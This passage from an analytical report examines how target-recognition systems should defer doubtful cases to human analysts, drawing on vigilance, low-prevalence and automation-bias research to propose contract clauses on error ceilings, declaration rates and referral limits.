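Lykouris and Weng study a content moderation queue in which the system must also learn which cases are risky. In 2023, Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month, or one for every four million posts. Platforms commonly send a post to review when its estimated harm falls between two fixed thresholds. This rule overfills the queue when posts surge or reviewers are away, and in quiet periods it leaves reviewers idle while mistakes go unchecked.

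Their rule estimates how much harm a wrong decision about a post does in each period and multiplies it by the number of periods for which the post will be seen. It sends the post to review if the weighted product exceeds the number of similar posts already waiting. If the rule is applied to vehicles with a weight of 1, and five similar cases are waiting, a launcher expected to stay in place for 30 minutes at a loss of 0.5 a minute scores 15 and joins the queue. A truck that will be gone in 10 minutes, at a loss of 0.2 a minute, scores 2 and does not. They prove that the loss from using only the machine or only people grows at least in proportion to the longest lifetime of a case, while the loss under their rule grows with its square root.

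*To Defer or Not to Defer?* measures how much the experts' speed matters. The queue holds a limited number of cases, and the best rule defers less as the queue fills and not at all once it is full. In a simulation where the language model alone was right 68% of the time, the combined system reached 77.1% with an expert who finished a case in one round out of five, and 99.4% with one who finished a case every round. With the slow expert, the system on average deferred only answers it estimated were less than about 27% likely to be right, compared with 87.5% for the fast expert.

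In a separate test on medical exam questions, two rules that ignored the queue kept it full in 41% to 56% of rounds when the expert was slow. Their excess loss over the best possible rule was more than 200 times that of the better queue-aware method. The experts in these experiments were always right, so the accuracy figures are upper limits for a team of real analysts.

If a rule relaxes its cut-offs as the queue grows, an opponent can also make the labels less reliable by filling the queue with cheap decoys and odd-looking vehicles. If a programme holds the "hostile" cut-off at 0.99 and relaxes only the "non-hostile" one, a crowded queue leads to more missed threats. The programme can instead hold both cut-offs and let cases expire.

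Wang and Rachev prove that better tuning eventually stops helping. If a safety limit requires people to review more cases, on average, than the staff can clear, either the queue grows without end or the system breaks the limit. Long backlogs can form even when the average is within capacity. Suppose an analyst who can clear 30 cases an hour receives 20 an hour for 27 hours and then 100 an hour for three hours of fog. The average is 28, but the fog leaves a backlog of 210 cases, which takes 21 hours to clear once the rate returns to 20 an hour. To avoid this, the unit would need more analysts on call for bad weather or would have to search less ground until the weather improved.

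## Keeping analysts accurate on the cases they receive

An analyst's error rate helps determine how much a system should defer. Experiments show that error rates depend on how long people have been watching, how rare the targets are, how good the software's advice is and what the screen shows beside the object. Most of the experiments tested students, online volunteers or medical staff. One tested soldiers, who judged an approaching figure in virtual reality. None tested imagery analysts on cases that a recognition system had deferred.

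### Long watches

Radar operators in the Second World War missed more signals the longer they watched. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem by having people watch a pointer move round a clock-like dial in single steps and report an occasional double step. Detection fell most clearly after the first half hour of a two-hour session, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

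*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, compares results from three laboratories that presented about 30 signals an hour. People detected two thirds to 85% of the signals at the start and half to three quarters at the end. In demanding tasks, the decline can begin within five minutes, according to *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*.

Psychologists still disagree about why people miss more signals as a session goes on. People may become less able to tell a signal from the background, or they may want stronger evidence before they report one. They may also stop looking for a few seconds at a time. The review finds that people grew more cautious in many experiments. It also finds that some apparent losses of ability are measurement errors, which arise when people raise so few false alarms that the number can hardly fall further. A 1978 analysis of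 30 studies, described in the review, suggests that people report fewer signals over time because they begin a session expecting more than there are and then learn the real rate.

Letting people act on what they detect can help them stay accurate. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019) describes two earlier drone simulations. In the first, participants detected fewer threat warnings as a 32-minute session went on. In a follow-up, participants could destroy each threat they detected by using the mouse, and the decline disappeared.

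Wohleber et al. had 131 psychology students supervise four simulated drones for two hours. One task showed still images of two to seven tanks, some friendly and some hostile. The two kinds differed slightly in shape and barrel length. Software put red boxes round the tanks it classified as hostile, and the student had 20 seconds to authorise or refuse a strike. The software was right 60% of the time for one group and 87% for the other.

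Students using the less reliable software stayed about as accurate for the first 45 minutes, then became less accurate over the next hour. Their accuracy recovered in the last 15 minutes, when they could see on the map that the drones were near the end of their routes. The decline was smaller with the more reliable software. In both groups, students let more images expire unopened after the first 45 minutes.

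Like a deferred case, these images stayed available until the student answered or time ran out. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that classic vigilance experiments use brief signals instead. Mackworth's results therefore probably apply better to an analyst watching live video than to one working through a queue of still images.

### Rare targets

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even in a short session. In a 2005 study by Wolfe and colleagues that used an artificial baggage-screening task, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Eye tracking shows that people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare, and they also answer "absent" sooner (reviewed in *Using Eye Movements to Understand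 how Security Screeners Search for Threats*). *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no such rise in misses, even among novices, perhaps because its task was fairly easy.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much stronger evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other objects hardly changed. The average shift in caution was 1.8 standard deviations. That figure is probably too high, because smaller studies reported larger shifts and usable data were available for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified. Radiologists and airport security officers did not differ reliably from novices.

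Suppose, as an invented example, that the strength of evidence that a vehicle is hostile follows one bell curve for hostile vehicles and another for harmless ones, with centres two standard deviations apart. An analyst whose cut-off is halfway between the centres misses 16% of hostile vehicles and labels 16% of harmless ones hostile. If a more cautious analyst requires evidence half a standard deviation stronger before labelling a vehicle hostile, misses rise to 31% and false hostile labels fall to 7%. Among 1,000 vehicles of which 50 are hostile, the cautious analyst misses 15 threats instead of 8, but wrongly labels 63 harmless vehicles hostile instead of 151.

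With the earlier penalties of 100 for a false hostile label and 20 for a missed threat, the cautious analyst does far less harm. For a convoy that needs warning of rocket launchers, a miss may be the worse error, which would make the same caution dangerous.

A deferral queue can contain few targets. If the district in the earlier example had 20 tanks instead of 100, the classifier would leave 84 objects unlabelled, and 4 of them, about 5%, would be tanks. In most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues analysed, target prevalence was between 2% and 5%.

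Deferral points the analyst to a particular object, which removes the need to search, but analysts probably remain reluctant to call it a target when targets are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people first picked the item most like the target and then decided whether it was one. The effect of rarity returned in the second step.

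### False alerts and poor advice

People who receive many false alerts may start to ignore true ones, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. In the district with 20 tanks, most "tank" labels were wrong, and an analyst who learns to dismiss those labels will probably dismiss some correct ones too. Network-security analysts also sift through large numbers of mostly false alerts, according to *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*.

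Wohleber et al. measured how often students accepted the software's recommendations. On the tank images, students accepted them more often than the software's accuracy justified at the start, and less often than it justified by the end. Acceptance fell more steeply with the less reliable software, but this is only weak evidence for a cry-wolf effect. Acceptance also fell with the more reliable software, and the measure does not separate false boxes from missing ones. The researchers suggest that tired students treated checking the recommendation as an extra task and dropped it.

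Withholding doubtful labels should reduce false alerts. But if nearly every deferred object turns out to be a bus or a tractor, reviewing the queue may tire analysts in the same way that false alerts do.

Automation bias is the opposite problem, in which people rely too much on wrong advice. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested 259 clinicians in nine US states on written cases of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any combination of them or none, and the clinicians chose treatments. For conditions where the software's predictions were nearly all wrong, clinicians made the right decision 62% of the time without software and 50% of the time when they saw its predictions.

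Wickens and Dixon reviewed 20 studies in 2007 and found that an aid less than about 70% reliable was worse than no aid. Wohleber et al. chose reliabilities of 60% and 87% to fall on either side of that threshold. The students in their experiment were more accurate with the more reliable software, but no group worked without software, so the experiment did not test the threshold.

The accuracy that software needs in order to help an analyst probably varies with the task. Suppose an analyst who is right on 80% of images adopts the software's answer on half of them without checking. If the software is right 60% of the time, the analyst's accuracy falls to 70%. The software would have to be right more than 80% of the time to help this analyst, but 70% would be enough to help one who gets only 62% of the images right alone. A programme should therefore test its analysts on the same images with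 and without the software.

### Harder cases and fewer easy ones

The software labels the clear images and defers the rest, so analysts receive the vehicles that are distant, half hidden or under netting. In the wildlife study, *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, the software was right on 97.8% of the photographs it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred.

People found the deferred photographs hard too. The researchers recruited 198 people online and showed them a selection of deferred photographs on which the software was right exactly half the time. When told nothing about the software or its guesses, participants were right on 58%. They were right on about half of the photographs the software had got wrong, no better than chance, and on 66% of those it had got right. An analyst's score on a representative set of images therefore probably overstates their accuracy on deferred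 images, so testers should measure accuracy on those.

Easy cases may also help analysts maintain their skill. Seeing a clear image of a launcher in this month's light reminds an analyst what to look for in a blurred one. If the software labels all the clear images, analysts may gradually lose the practice they need to judge the hard ones. The experiments described here took between 20 minutes and a few hours per person, which is too short to show whether this happens.

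A programme could help keep analysts accurate by also sending them a sample of objects that the software labelled confidently. Adding two of these for every 20 deferred cases increases the workload by a tenth. The sample would also show how often analysts disagree with confident labels, including labels for objects outside the library.

### What to show beside a deferred object

The wildlife study also tested what to tell people about a deferred photograph. Each participant judged 80 photographs, 20 with each of four messages. The first two figures below come directly from the study, and the other two are approximations calculated from its averages.

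| Message shown with the photograph | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The software deferred | 61.9% |
| The software's guess | About 56% |
| The software deferred, and its guess | About 59% |

Telling people only that the software had deferred raised their accuracy by 3.5 points. The researchers believe participants expected a difficult image and concentrated harder. Also telling them the software's guess removed most of the gain.

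Compared with no message, a correct guess raised accuracy by 5.1 points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. This seems to be because people already agreed with most of the correct guesses, so the wrong ones could change more answers. At those rates, showing a guess raises overall accuracy only if the guess is right more than 63% of the time, but the software was right on only 57.7% of all the photographs it deferred.

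A display can still show the part of a label that is reliable, such as "tracked armoured vehicle" for the tank under netting.

Telling analysts only that the system has deferred to them can also have side effects. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, one group of clinicians saw the software's predictions for all three conditions. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the predictions that were nearly all wrong. The table covers only the conditions where the predictions were nearly all wrong.

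| Treatment decisions | No software | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated when not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Not treated when needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to about its original level, but clinicians still missed 42% of the treatments patients needed. They also rated the cases as slightly harder. All had confirmed beforehand that a deferral was not a judgment about the patient. The researchers suggest that clinicians may still have taken it as a sign that the condition was absent, or that conditions with a displayed prediction may have come to mind more easily.

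Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used decision software and by 2 points among those who had. This suggests that experience helps, but the experienced clinicians were older and more often physicians. Every clinician also did the cases without software first, so waning effort during the survey may explain part of the difference.

The wildlife software either gave its full answer or withheld it, while the clinical software withheld one prediction and showed others. A screen that labels most vehicles and marks one "unknown" is more like the clinical test, so analysts may tend to treat that vehicle as harmless. Requiring an explicit answer may not prevent this, because the clinicians made a similar mistake even though they had to rate how likely every condition was.

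In an army study, *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024), showing soldiers confidence estimates made little difference to the overall error rate. The study tested 36 active-duty US soldiers and analysed the results of 29. In virtual reality, a figure wearing a mixture of friendly and enemy camouflage walked towards the soldier from 50 or 75 metres away, marked by a box. In some trials, a bar or a row of ten dots above the box also showed how likely the figure was to be an enemy.

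The dots and the bar did affect the soldiers' caution about distant figures in unmixed camouflage. With only the box, 18% of "enemy" answers and 38% of "friendly" answers were wrong. The share of "enemy" answers that were wrong rose to 33% with the dots and 39% with the bar. The researchers conclude that soldiers trusted the software more when they could not see well.

The evidence is weak. The 18% figure has an uncertainty range of 6% to 34%, and the range printed for the 39% figure does not include 39%. The soldiers also answered in about three seconds on average, probably much faster than an analyst working on stills would. But deferred objects are often hard to see, so the effect, if real, would matter most for them.

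*An informative confidence metric for ATR* argues that every declaration shown to an image analyst needs a reliability estimate, but that advice concerns objects the system has labelled. For deferred objects, the wildlife and army results support hiding the system's guess and its score, at least until the analyst has answered. None of these experiments tested showing the guess afterwards.

### Breaks, feedback and rewards

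Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline in detection, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. In a 1958 experiment described in the vigilance review, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. Drone units typically change crews about every eight hours, long after the decline appears in the laboratory.

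The students in the drone simulation performed steadily for about 45 minutes, so that would be a reasonable first guess for how long an analyst should stay at the screen. If each analyst spends the other 15 minutes of every hour away from it, keeping eight seats filled takes 11 analysts on shift. Supervisors would have to test the interval on their own staff, because the evidence comes from students and laboratory volunteers.

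Feedback helps people stay alert but can make them too reluctant to report rare targets. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift towards caution was about one standard deviation larger when people learned the right answer after every image, presumably because the answer was usually that no target was there. Summaries after a block of images had no reliable effect, but all the data on them came from one publication.

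In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards for different targets improved the detection of rare ones, but rarity had a stronger effect than reward. Some researchers have reduced the effect of rarity by falsely telling people that they had missed targets. A military unit that did this would risk losing its analysts' trust in genuine feedback. According to Becker and colleagues, other remedies have failed, including making people wait before answering and showing them the areas they had not yet looked at.

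### Planted cases

Many countries require airports to insert false images of weapons into the scans of real bags. A screener who spots one learns immediately that it was planted, and supervisors use the results to decide who needs more training. Becker and colleagues tested whether planted cases also help people find real targets.

In one experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Half the students also saw 50 planted displays mixed in with the rest. These always contained a T, and its position was shown after the student answered. The other half got feedback on a separate block of 50 displays, half of which contained a T. Both methods improved detection of the real targets, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

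In the second experiment, students searched for two targets, T and O. When all the planted displays contained the same letter, detection of the other did not improve. In a third experiment, planted displays raised detection from 68% to 76%. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at items resembling the letter that appeared most often in planted displays, and did not search more items overall. A fourth experiment suggested that planted displays work by making targets seem more common, and that the feedback matters less.

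Becker and colleagues argue that planted cases improve people's ability to find targets without making them readier to report one. That is hard to establish when false alarms are so rare. A drop in caution big enough to raise detection from 68% to 76% would raise a false-alarm rate of 1% to less than 2%, and an experiment could easily miss that increase. An earlier attempt, using bursts in which targets were common, did increase false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection beyond what two readers achieved.

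For target recognition, these results suggest that planting images of one launcher type may not help analysts find a type that looks different. Planted cases also add work. In the earlier example, planting at the rate Becker and colleagues used would raise the load from 20 real cases an hour to 24 cases in total, and the mean time to an answer from 6 minutes to 10. The system must also remove planted objects before they reach a commander's map.

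A unit can check analysts' answers immediately on planted cases, because it already knows what those images show. It can use the results to estimate how often each analyst labels a hostile vehicle harmless or a harmless one hostile, and to notice when accuracy falls during a shift. The estimates will be too favourable if the planted images are clearer than the ones the system defers.

### A second reader

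A second analyst can check each case without seeing the first analyst's answer. Suppose that, like the cautious analyst above, each misses 31% of hostile vehicles and labels 7% of harmless ones hostile, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule for labelling a vehicle hostile | Hostile vehicles missed | Harmless vehicles labelled hostile |
|---|---|---|
| One analyst decides | 31% | 7% |
| Either analyst says "hostile" | 10% | 13% |
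| Both analysts say "hostile" | 52% | 0.4% |

When two analysts read the same case, a unit that warns convoys might accept a "hostile" from either one, while a strike cell might require both to agree. A blurred image is hard for everyone, so the analysts' errors are not independent, and a second reader helps less than if they were. Becker and colleagues report that a second reader reduced the effect of rarity in one study but not in another, and they warn that the cost may be prohibitive. Reading every case twice doubles the analysts' work, but a unit could reserve second reads for cases where a mistake would be most serious.

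The second reader should not see the first analyst's answer. In the wildlife study, seeing the software's guess increased people's agreement with it by 12 percentage points when they were unsure and by 5 points when they were confident. A colleague's answer would probably have a similar influence, so the second reader would catch fewer of the first analyst's mistakes.

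## Writing the requirement: declaration rate alongside accuracy

Suppose a contract requires 95% of a recognition system's labels to be correct. With the 20 objects in the earlier risk-coverage example, the supplier could meet this requirement by setting the threshold at 0.97. The system would label three objects, all correctly, and leave the other 17 unlabelled. If the contract instead required the system to label 95% of objects, the supplier could lower the threshold to zero, and a quarter of the labels would be wrong.

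Requiring a minimum declaration rate and a minimum accuracy may still not be enough. In a district where nine vehicles in ten are civilian trucks, a program that labels every vehicle "truck" has a declaration rate of 100% and an accuracy of 90%. It would meet a 90% minimum for each but never find a hostile vehicle. A useful requirement therefore needs separate limits for different types of object and error.

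### Laine and Bauer's framework

Laine and Bauer treat such limits as constraints in an optimisation problem. A decision-maker sets limits on errors and non-declarations instead of assigning costs to them, and a search finds the system settings that perform best within those limits. Kim sets out the mathematics.

Each object belongs to one of three true classes: "target of the day" (the enemy type that commanders most want to find, such as a rocket launcher), "other hostile", or "friend or neutral". The system gives each object one of these labels or makes no declaration. Here are invented results for 1,000 objects.

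| True class | Labelled "target of the day" | Labelled "other hostile" | Labelled "friend or neutral" | No declaration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target of the day (T) | 36 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 50 |
| Other hostile (H) | 6 | 108 | 8 | 28 | 150 |
| Friend or neutral (F) | 2 | 8 | 726 | 64 | 800 |
| Total | 44 | 120 | 736 | 100 | 1,000 |

A critical error confuses a hostile object with a friend or neutral, in either direction. Four cells of the table contain such errors. The probability of a critical error, given that the system makes a declaration, is

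[P("T"|F) × P(F) + P("H"|F) × P(F) + P("F"|H) × P(H) + P("F"|T) × P(T)] / [1 − P("N"|T) × P(T) − P("N"|H) × P(H) − P("N"|F) × P(F)].

Here P("T"|F) is the share of friends and neutrals that the system labels "target of the day", P(F) is the base rate of friends and neutrals, and "N" means no declaration. The numerator is the sum of the four kinds of critical error, and the denominator is the declaration rate. The table has 2 + 8 + 8 + 2 = 20 critical errors among 900 declared objects, or 2.2%.

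A non-critical error confuses the target of the day with another hostile type. There are 4 + 6 = 10 of these, or 1.1% of declarations. Turnbaugh points out that they can still lead to poor decisions, such as choosing the wrong weapon.

A decision-maker might set ceilings of 3% for critical errors, 2% for non-critical errors and 10% for non-declarations. The example system meets all three.

The search covers the choice of sensors, the rule for combining their results, the minimum number of looks at each object and the thresholds. It discards any combination that breaks a ceiling. Among the rest, it picks the one with the highest value of

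true positive rate / expected time to decide.

Suppose the example system correctly labels 72% of the launchers and takes an average of 30 seconds per object, for a value of 1.44 per minute. An extra look raises the share of launchers correctly labeled to 80% but increases the average time to 40 seconds, so the value falls to 1.20. The search therefore selects the faster setting.

The ratio can also reward speed too much. A setting that finds only 40% of the launchers, but does so in 15 seconds, has a value of 1.60, the best of the three. The ceiling on non-declarations might not prevent this, because launchers are only 5% of the objects. Withholding a label from 30 of the 50 launchers uses just 3 of the 10 percentage points allowed.

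Turnbaugh builds on this work and adds a minimum true positive rate. A minimum above 40% would rule out the fast setting. The extended version also sets minimums for the declaration rate and the share of out-of-library objects that the system detects, and it limits the system's cost, size and weight.

The limits in a requirement can be so tight that very few threshold settings meet them, as with Albrecht's template-based classifier. A small change in the sensor or the scene could easily push such a system out of compliance, so a buyer should ask the supplier what share of the settings meets the limits.

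### Why the base rate has to be in the contract

The table shows results on 10,000 objects for a hypothetical system that labels 90% of hostile objects correctly and labels 1% of the others hostile. To keep the example simple, the system never withholds a label.

| Share of objects that are hostile | Correct "hostile" labels | Wrong "hostile" labels | Share of "hostile" labels that are wrong | Critical error |
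|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 50 | 1% | 5.5% |
| 10% | 900 | 90 | 9% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 52% | 1.1% |

As with the "tank" labels earlier, a larger share of the "hostile" labels are wrong when true targets are rarer. To bring that share back from 52% to 1%, the system would have to label at most about 1 in 11,000 harmless objects hostile, instead of 1 in 100.

Critical error, by contrast, falls from 5.5% to 1.1% as hostile objects become rarer, because correct "friend" labels make up most of the declarations. With a 2% ceiling on critical error, the system would fail on the even test set and pass in the district where most of its hostile labels are wrong. A buyer who adopts Laine and Bauer's formula therefore also needs a ceiling on the share of hostile labels that are wrong, measured at a stated base rate.

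*Automatic Target Recognition User Interface Tool* (Kerns, 2007) presents a spreadsheet that plots the chance that a label is right and lets the user change the base rates. A supplier could deliver a similar chart with the system so that users can adjust the base rates, since the mix of vehicles in a district will change during a campaign.

### Limits that no threshold can meet

Ralston (1999), in *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, applies a version of Chow's rule to identifying aircraft. The paper's example combines four independent sources with invented error rates: an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer, a sensor that recognises aircraft types, a visual sighting and reports from a data network. The system can assign one of five designations: "hostile", "unknown, assume enemy", "unknown evaluated", "unknown, assume friend" and "friend".

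With nine friendly aircraft for every hostile one, the rule with the lowest expected cost designates only 13% of hostile aircraft "hostile" and puts 65% in the "unknown, assume enemy" group. With 99 friendly aircraft for every hostile one, which Ralston suggests could happen after several days of a successful air campaign, the rule never designates anything "hostile".

Multiplying Ralston's figures shows that when all four sources point to a hostile aircraft, the combined evidence is 270 times as likely for a hostile aircraft as for a friendly one. If only 1 aircraft in 100 is hostile, the odds are 270 to 99, so the aircraft still has a 27% chance of being friendly. No other combination of results gives stronger evidence that an aircraft is hostile. If a contract allowed at most 5% of hostile labels to be wrong, this system could therefore never call anything hostile, and adding any minimum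 for hostile declarations would make the contract impossible to fulfil.

The buyer can then loosen a limit, accept that the system will make no declarations when hostile aircraft are rare, or pay for more evidence. In Ralston's example, adding three independent sources of evidence cuts the share of friendly aircraft labelled hostile from about 1% to 0.2%, at a setting that finds half of the hostile aircraft.

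Ralston also describes a rule under which the system may call no more than 1% of friendly aircraft "hostile" and no more than 1% of hostile aircraft "friend", and makes no declaration when it can't meet both limits. As a result, it often gives no identification. Ralston wrote the paper for a US joint air and missile defence organisation, but the 1% is an illustration, not an official standard.

Turnbaugh expresses the limits as symbols and leaves their values to a decision-maker. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* argues that automated identification must convey uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance to its users. That argument supports telling operators why a label is missing. None of these works is a procurement document, so a programme that borrows their structure still has to choose its own numbers.

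### A model requirement

*Definitions and Performance Measures* advises buyers to describe what they want in "excruciating detail", because sellers will describe their products in the best possible terms. The example below is for a fictional unit whose drones carry infrared cameras and pass 1,000 objects an hour to the classifier. Eight analysts are on duty, and each clears an average of 30 cases an hour.

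| Clause | Wording |
|---|---|
| Counting | The supplier shall report all rates from the same objects at the same threshold settings. Each physical object counts once per flight. Nobody may remove an object from the count after the test begins. |
| Objects and mix | Each 1,000 objects shall include 20 rocket launchers, 80 other hostile vehicles, 800 friendly or civilian vehicles of listed types, and 100 harmless vehicles outside the library. Only "launcher", "other hostile" and "friendly or civilian" count as labels. The supplier shall also report the share of wrong hostile labels when 1% and 50% of objects are hostile. |
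| Operating conditions | Every limit applies separately by day, at night, to vehicles under netting, and to vehicles with external loads such as fuel drums. |
| Error ceilings | No more than 5% of hostile labels shall be on friendly, civilian or out-of-library vehicles. The system shall label no more than 5% of hostile vehicles "friendly or civilian". No more than 10% of "launcher" labels shall be on other hostile vehicles. |
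| Declaration floor | The system shall label at least 80% of launchers, 80% of other hostile vehicles, and 90% of listed friendly and civilian vehicles. It shall correctly label at least 65% of all launchers in the scene, including those that the detector misses. |
| Confuser rejection | The system shall withhold a label from at least 85% of the vehicles of each confuser type in the test. |
| Time to answer | Within two minutes of the first image, and after no more than two further looks, the system shall label the object or withhold a label. It shall show the age of the image with every case it sends to an analyst. |
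| Referral ceiling | The system shall send no more than 25 cases an hour for each analyst at a screen. It shall show any other withheld object as "unknown, not reviewed" and count it separately. |
| Lost link | If the link to the analysts fails, the system shall keep the same thresholds, show withheld objects as "unknown, not reviewed", and store their images. When the link returns, it shall send only cases that have not expired. |

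The counting clause prevents disputes about how to calculate a rate. Laine uses "vertical" analysis for rates over the labels given, while Kim uses it for rates over the true classes, which are the columns in Kim's table. Even a printed formula may not be enough. Turnbaugh's formula for non-critical error adds a fraction for hostile vehicles to another for friendly ones. It gives about 38% for the confusion matrix from one test, but the dissertation reports 17.5%, which is the number of non-critical errors divided by all 3,600 objects. A contract should therefore include a small worked example for each rate.

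The clause on objects also has to specify which outputs count as labels. In Ralston's example with nine friends for every hostile aircraft, the declaration rate is 82% if only "hostile" and "friend" count, and 97% if the two "assume" designations count as well. For hostile aircraft alone, the rates are 22% and 94%. Graded labels can still be useful on a screen, and the supplier can report them separately.

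The 5% ceiling on wrong hostile labels is stricter than it looks. A system that only just meets its other limits will label about 75 of the 100 hostile vehicles as hostile, so it can wrongly label only about four of the 900 harmless vehicles as hostile, or roughly 1 in 225. On a test set with equal numbers of hostile and harmless vehicles, only 0.6% of the same system's hostile labels would be wrong, so a tester who uses such a set has to lower the limit to 0.6%.

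Separate ceilings for the two kinds of critical error keep one kind from using up the other's allowance. A single 1% ceiling on critical errors would permit about eight an hour. If all eight were harmless vehicles labelled hostile, nearly a tenth of the hostile labels would be wrong.

The declaration floor covers only vehicles in the library, because a floor over all objects would reward a system for labelling buses and tractors as tanks. A system that just meets the floor withholds labels from 20 hostile vehicles and 80 friendly or civilian vehicles in the library each hour. If it also rejects all 100 out-of-library vehicles, it withholds 200 labels an hour, the most the referral ceiling allows for eight analysts.

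With six analysts, the ceiling falls to 150 cases an hour. If the system still rejects all 100 out-of-library vehicles, it can refer only 50 of the 900 listed vehicles, so it has to label the other 94% without exceeding the error ceilings. If it can't, the unit has to search less ground or leave some withheld objects unreviewed. The figure of 25 cases per analyst also suits only a fairly large team. In the earlier queue model, eight analysts sharing 200 cases an hour answer in about three minutes on average, but one analyst with 25 cases an hour takes 12 minutes.

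The contract can hold the supplier to the system's two minutes, but the supplier doesn't control how fast the analysts work. It can control how many cases the system sends them and what information comes with each case.

Relaxing the thresholds during a lost link would reduce the number of unknowns on the screen but produce wrong labels. A half-hour failure at the maximum referral rate would leave 100 objects unreviewed, and many of the cases would be too old to be useful when the link returned. The referral clause does not apply to a missile seeker with no analyst, so the requirement must instead specify what the missile does after a non-declaration, such as not attacking the object.

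Each operating condition listed in the requirement makes the trial larger, because testers need enough objects in every condition to prove compliance. Each condition also needs a definition, and *Definitions and Performance Measures* warns that this includes terms as simple as "day" and "night". A buyer could limit the list to conditions that the unit expects to meet often or that have caused errors in earlier tests.

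### Meeting the words and missing the purpose

A supplier might do any of the following and still meet a simpler requirement for accuracy and declaration rate. Some of these may happen without intent to mislead.

| What the supplier does | Effect on the reported figures | Clause that prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Measures accuracy at a strict threshold and the declaration rate at a loose one | Both look good, but no single setting achieves both | Counting |
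| Counts every video frame of a parked truck | One easy vehicle adds 30 correct labels a second | Counting |
| Declares difficult targets exempt after seeing the results | Misses disappear from the score | Counting |
| Tests on a set in which half the objects are hostile | The share of wrong hostile labels looks far lower than it will be in use | Objects and mix |
| Gives vague labels such as "vehicle" | The declaration rate approaches 100% | Objects and mix |
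| Averages good daytime results with poor night-time ones | The average passes although the system fails at night | Operating conditions |
| Withholds labels from every hostile vehicle and labels the rest | The overall declaration rate can still be 90% | Declaration floor |
| Sets the detector to pass on only the clearest vehicles | Errors fall and the declaration rate rises | Declaration floor, through the limit on launchers in the scene |
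| Rejects almost everything | Confuser rejection approaches 100% | Declaration floor |
| Labels unfamiliar vehicles as known types | The overall declaration rate rises | Confuser rejection |
| Takes many extra looks at each object | The declaration rate rises while the sensor searches less ground | Time to answer |
| Leaves withheld objects off the display | Analysts receive few cases, so the system seems to need little staff | Referral ceiling |

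Some exemptions are reasonable. *Definitions and Performance Measures* describes "non-spec" targets, which testers do not expect the system to detect because they are out of range, mostly hidden or half outside the image. It also describes a "don't care" class of objects that do not affect the score, such as radar calibration reflectors. But its examples of non-spec targets include vehicles under camouflage netting, and exempting those would remove from the test the kind of vehicle an enemy would try to hide. The buyer and supplier should therefore agree on the exemptions, with reasons, before anyone collects test data.

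The detector can produce similar gaps. It may not process the edges of an image or the area above the skyline, and the software may discard frames of poor quality. A vehicle in one of these areas or frames never reaches the classifier, so it does not affect the declaration rate. The limit on launchers applies to every launcher in the scene, so it includes these losses. An equivalent limit for other hostile vehicles would cover their losses too, but the testers would have to establish the position and type of every such vehicle in the test area.

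If the buyer names the confusers in advance, a supplier could train the classifier to reject those particular vehicles without making it any better at rejecting others. To guard against this, the buyer can publish the categories, such as farm machinery, buses and military trucks, and keep some of the specific vehicle models secret until the test.

This secrecy has to cover only the confusers. *Definitions and Performance Measures* describes funding organisations that supply test data containing targets outside the agreed list and then complain that the system fails to report them. A buyer can't fairly hold a supplier to a floor on vehicle types that the contract omits. If the unit later needs the system to recognise a new launcher, the buyer has to add it to the list, provide or pay for training images, and accept that the old error and declaration figures may no longer hold.

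## Who sets the threshold and who may change it

Several threshold settings can usually meet the same contract, and the best one for a strike cell may be a poor one for a convoy an hour later. Someone has to choose the setting, and others may want to change it when the enemy moves, fog comes in or the analysts fall behind. The engineers who built the system, the office that bought it, the commander who uses it and the lawyers who advise the commander all have some claim to these decisions.

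### Four claims to the decision

Engineers know from measurement how errors and coverage change as the threshold moves, but they rarely know what the unit is about to do. Without other guidance, an engineer may well choose the threshold with the fewest total errors, which treats fratricide and a missed truck as equally bad.

Engineers can also change the effect of a threshold without changing its value, because retraining a classifier shifts the scores it assigns. Suppose the threshold is 0.9, and the old version scored 80% of objects above it and mislabelled 4% of those. A more confident new version might score 88% of objects above 0.9 and mislabel 7% of those. Any rule about who may change the threshold therefore has to cover software updates. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), US agencies must ensure that no company can materially modify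 an AI system that forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

The programme office sets the figure in the contract and pays for the tests that support it. If it fixes one setting for the whole force, the same rule produces the "hostile" label in every unit. But the office fixes the figure years before the system is used in combat, based on an assumed enemy and mix of vehicles.

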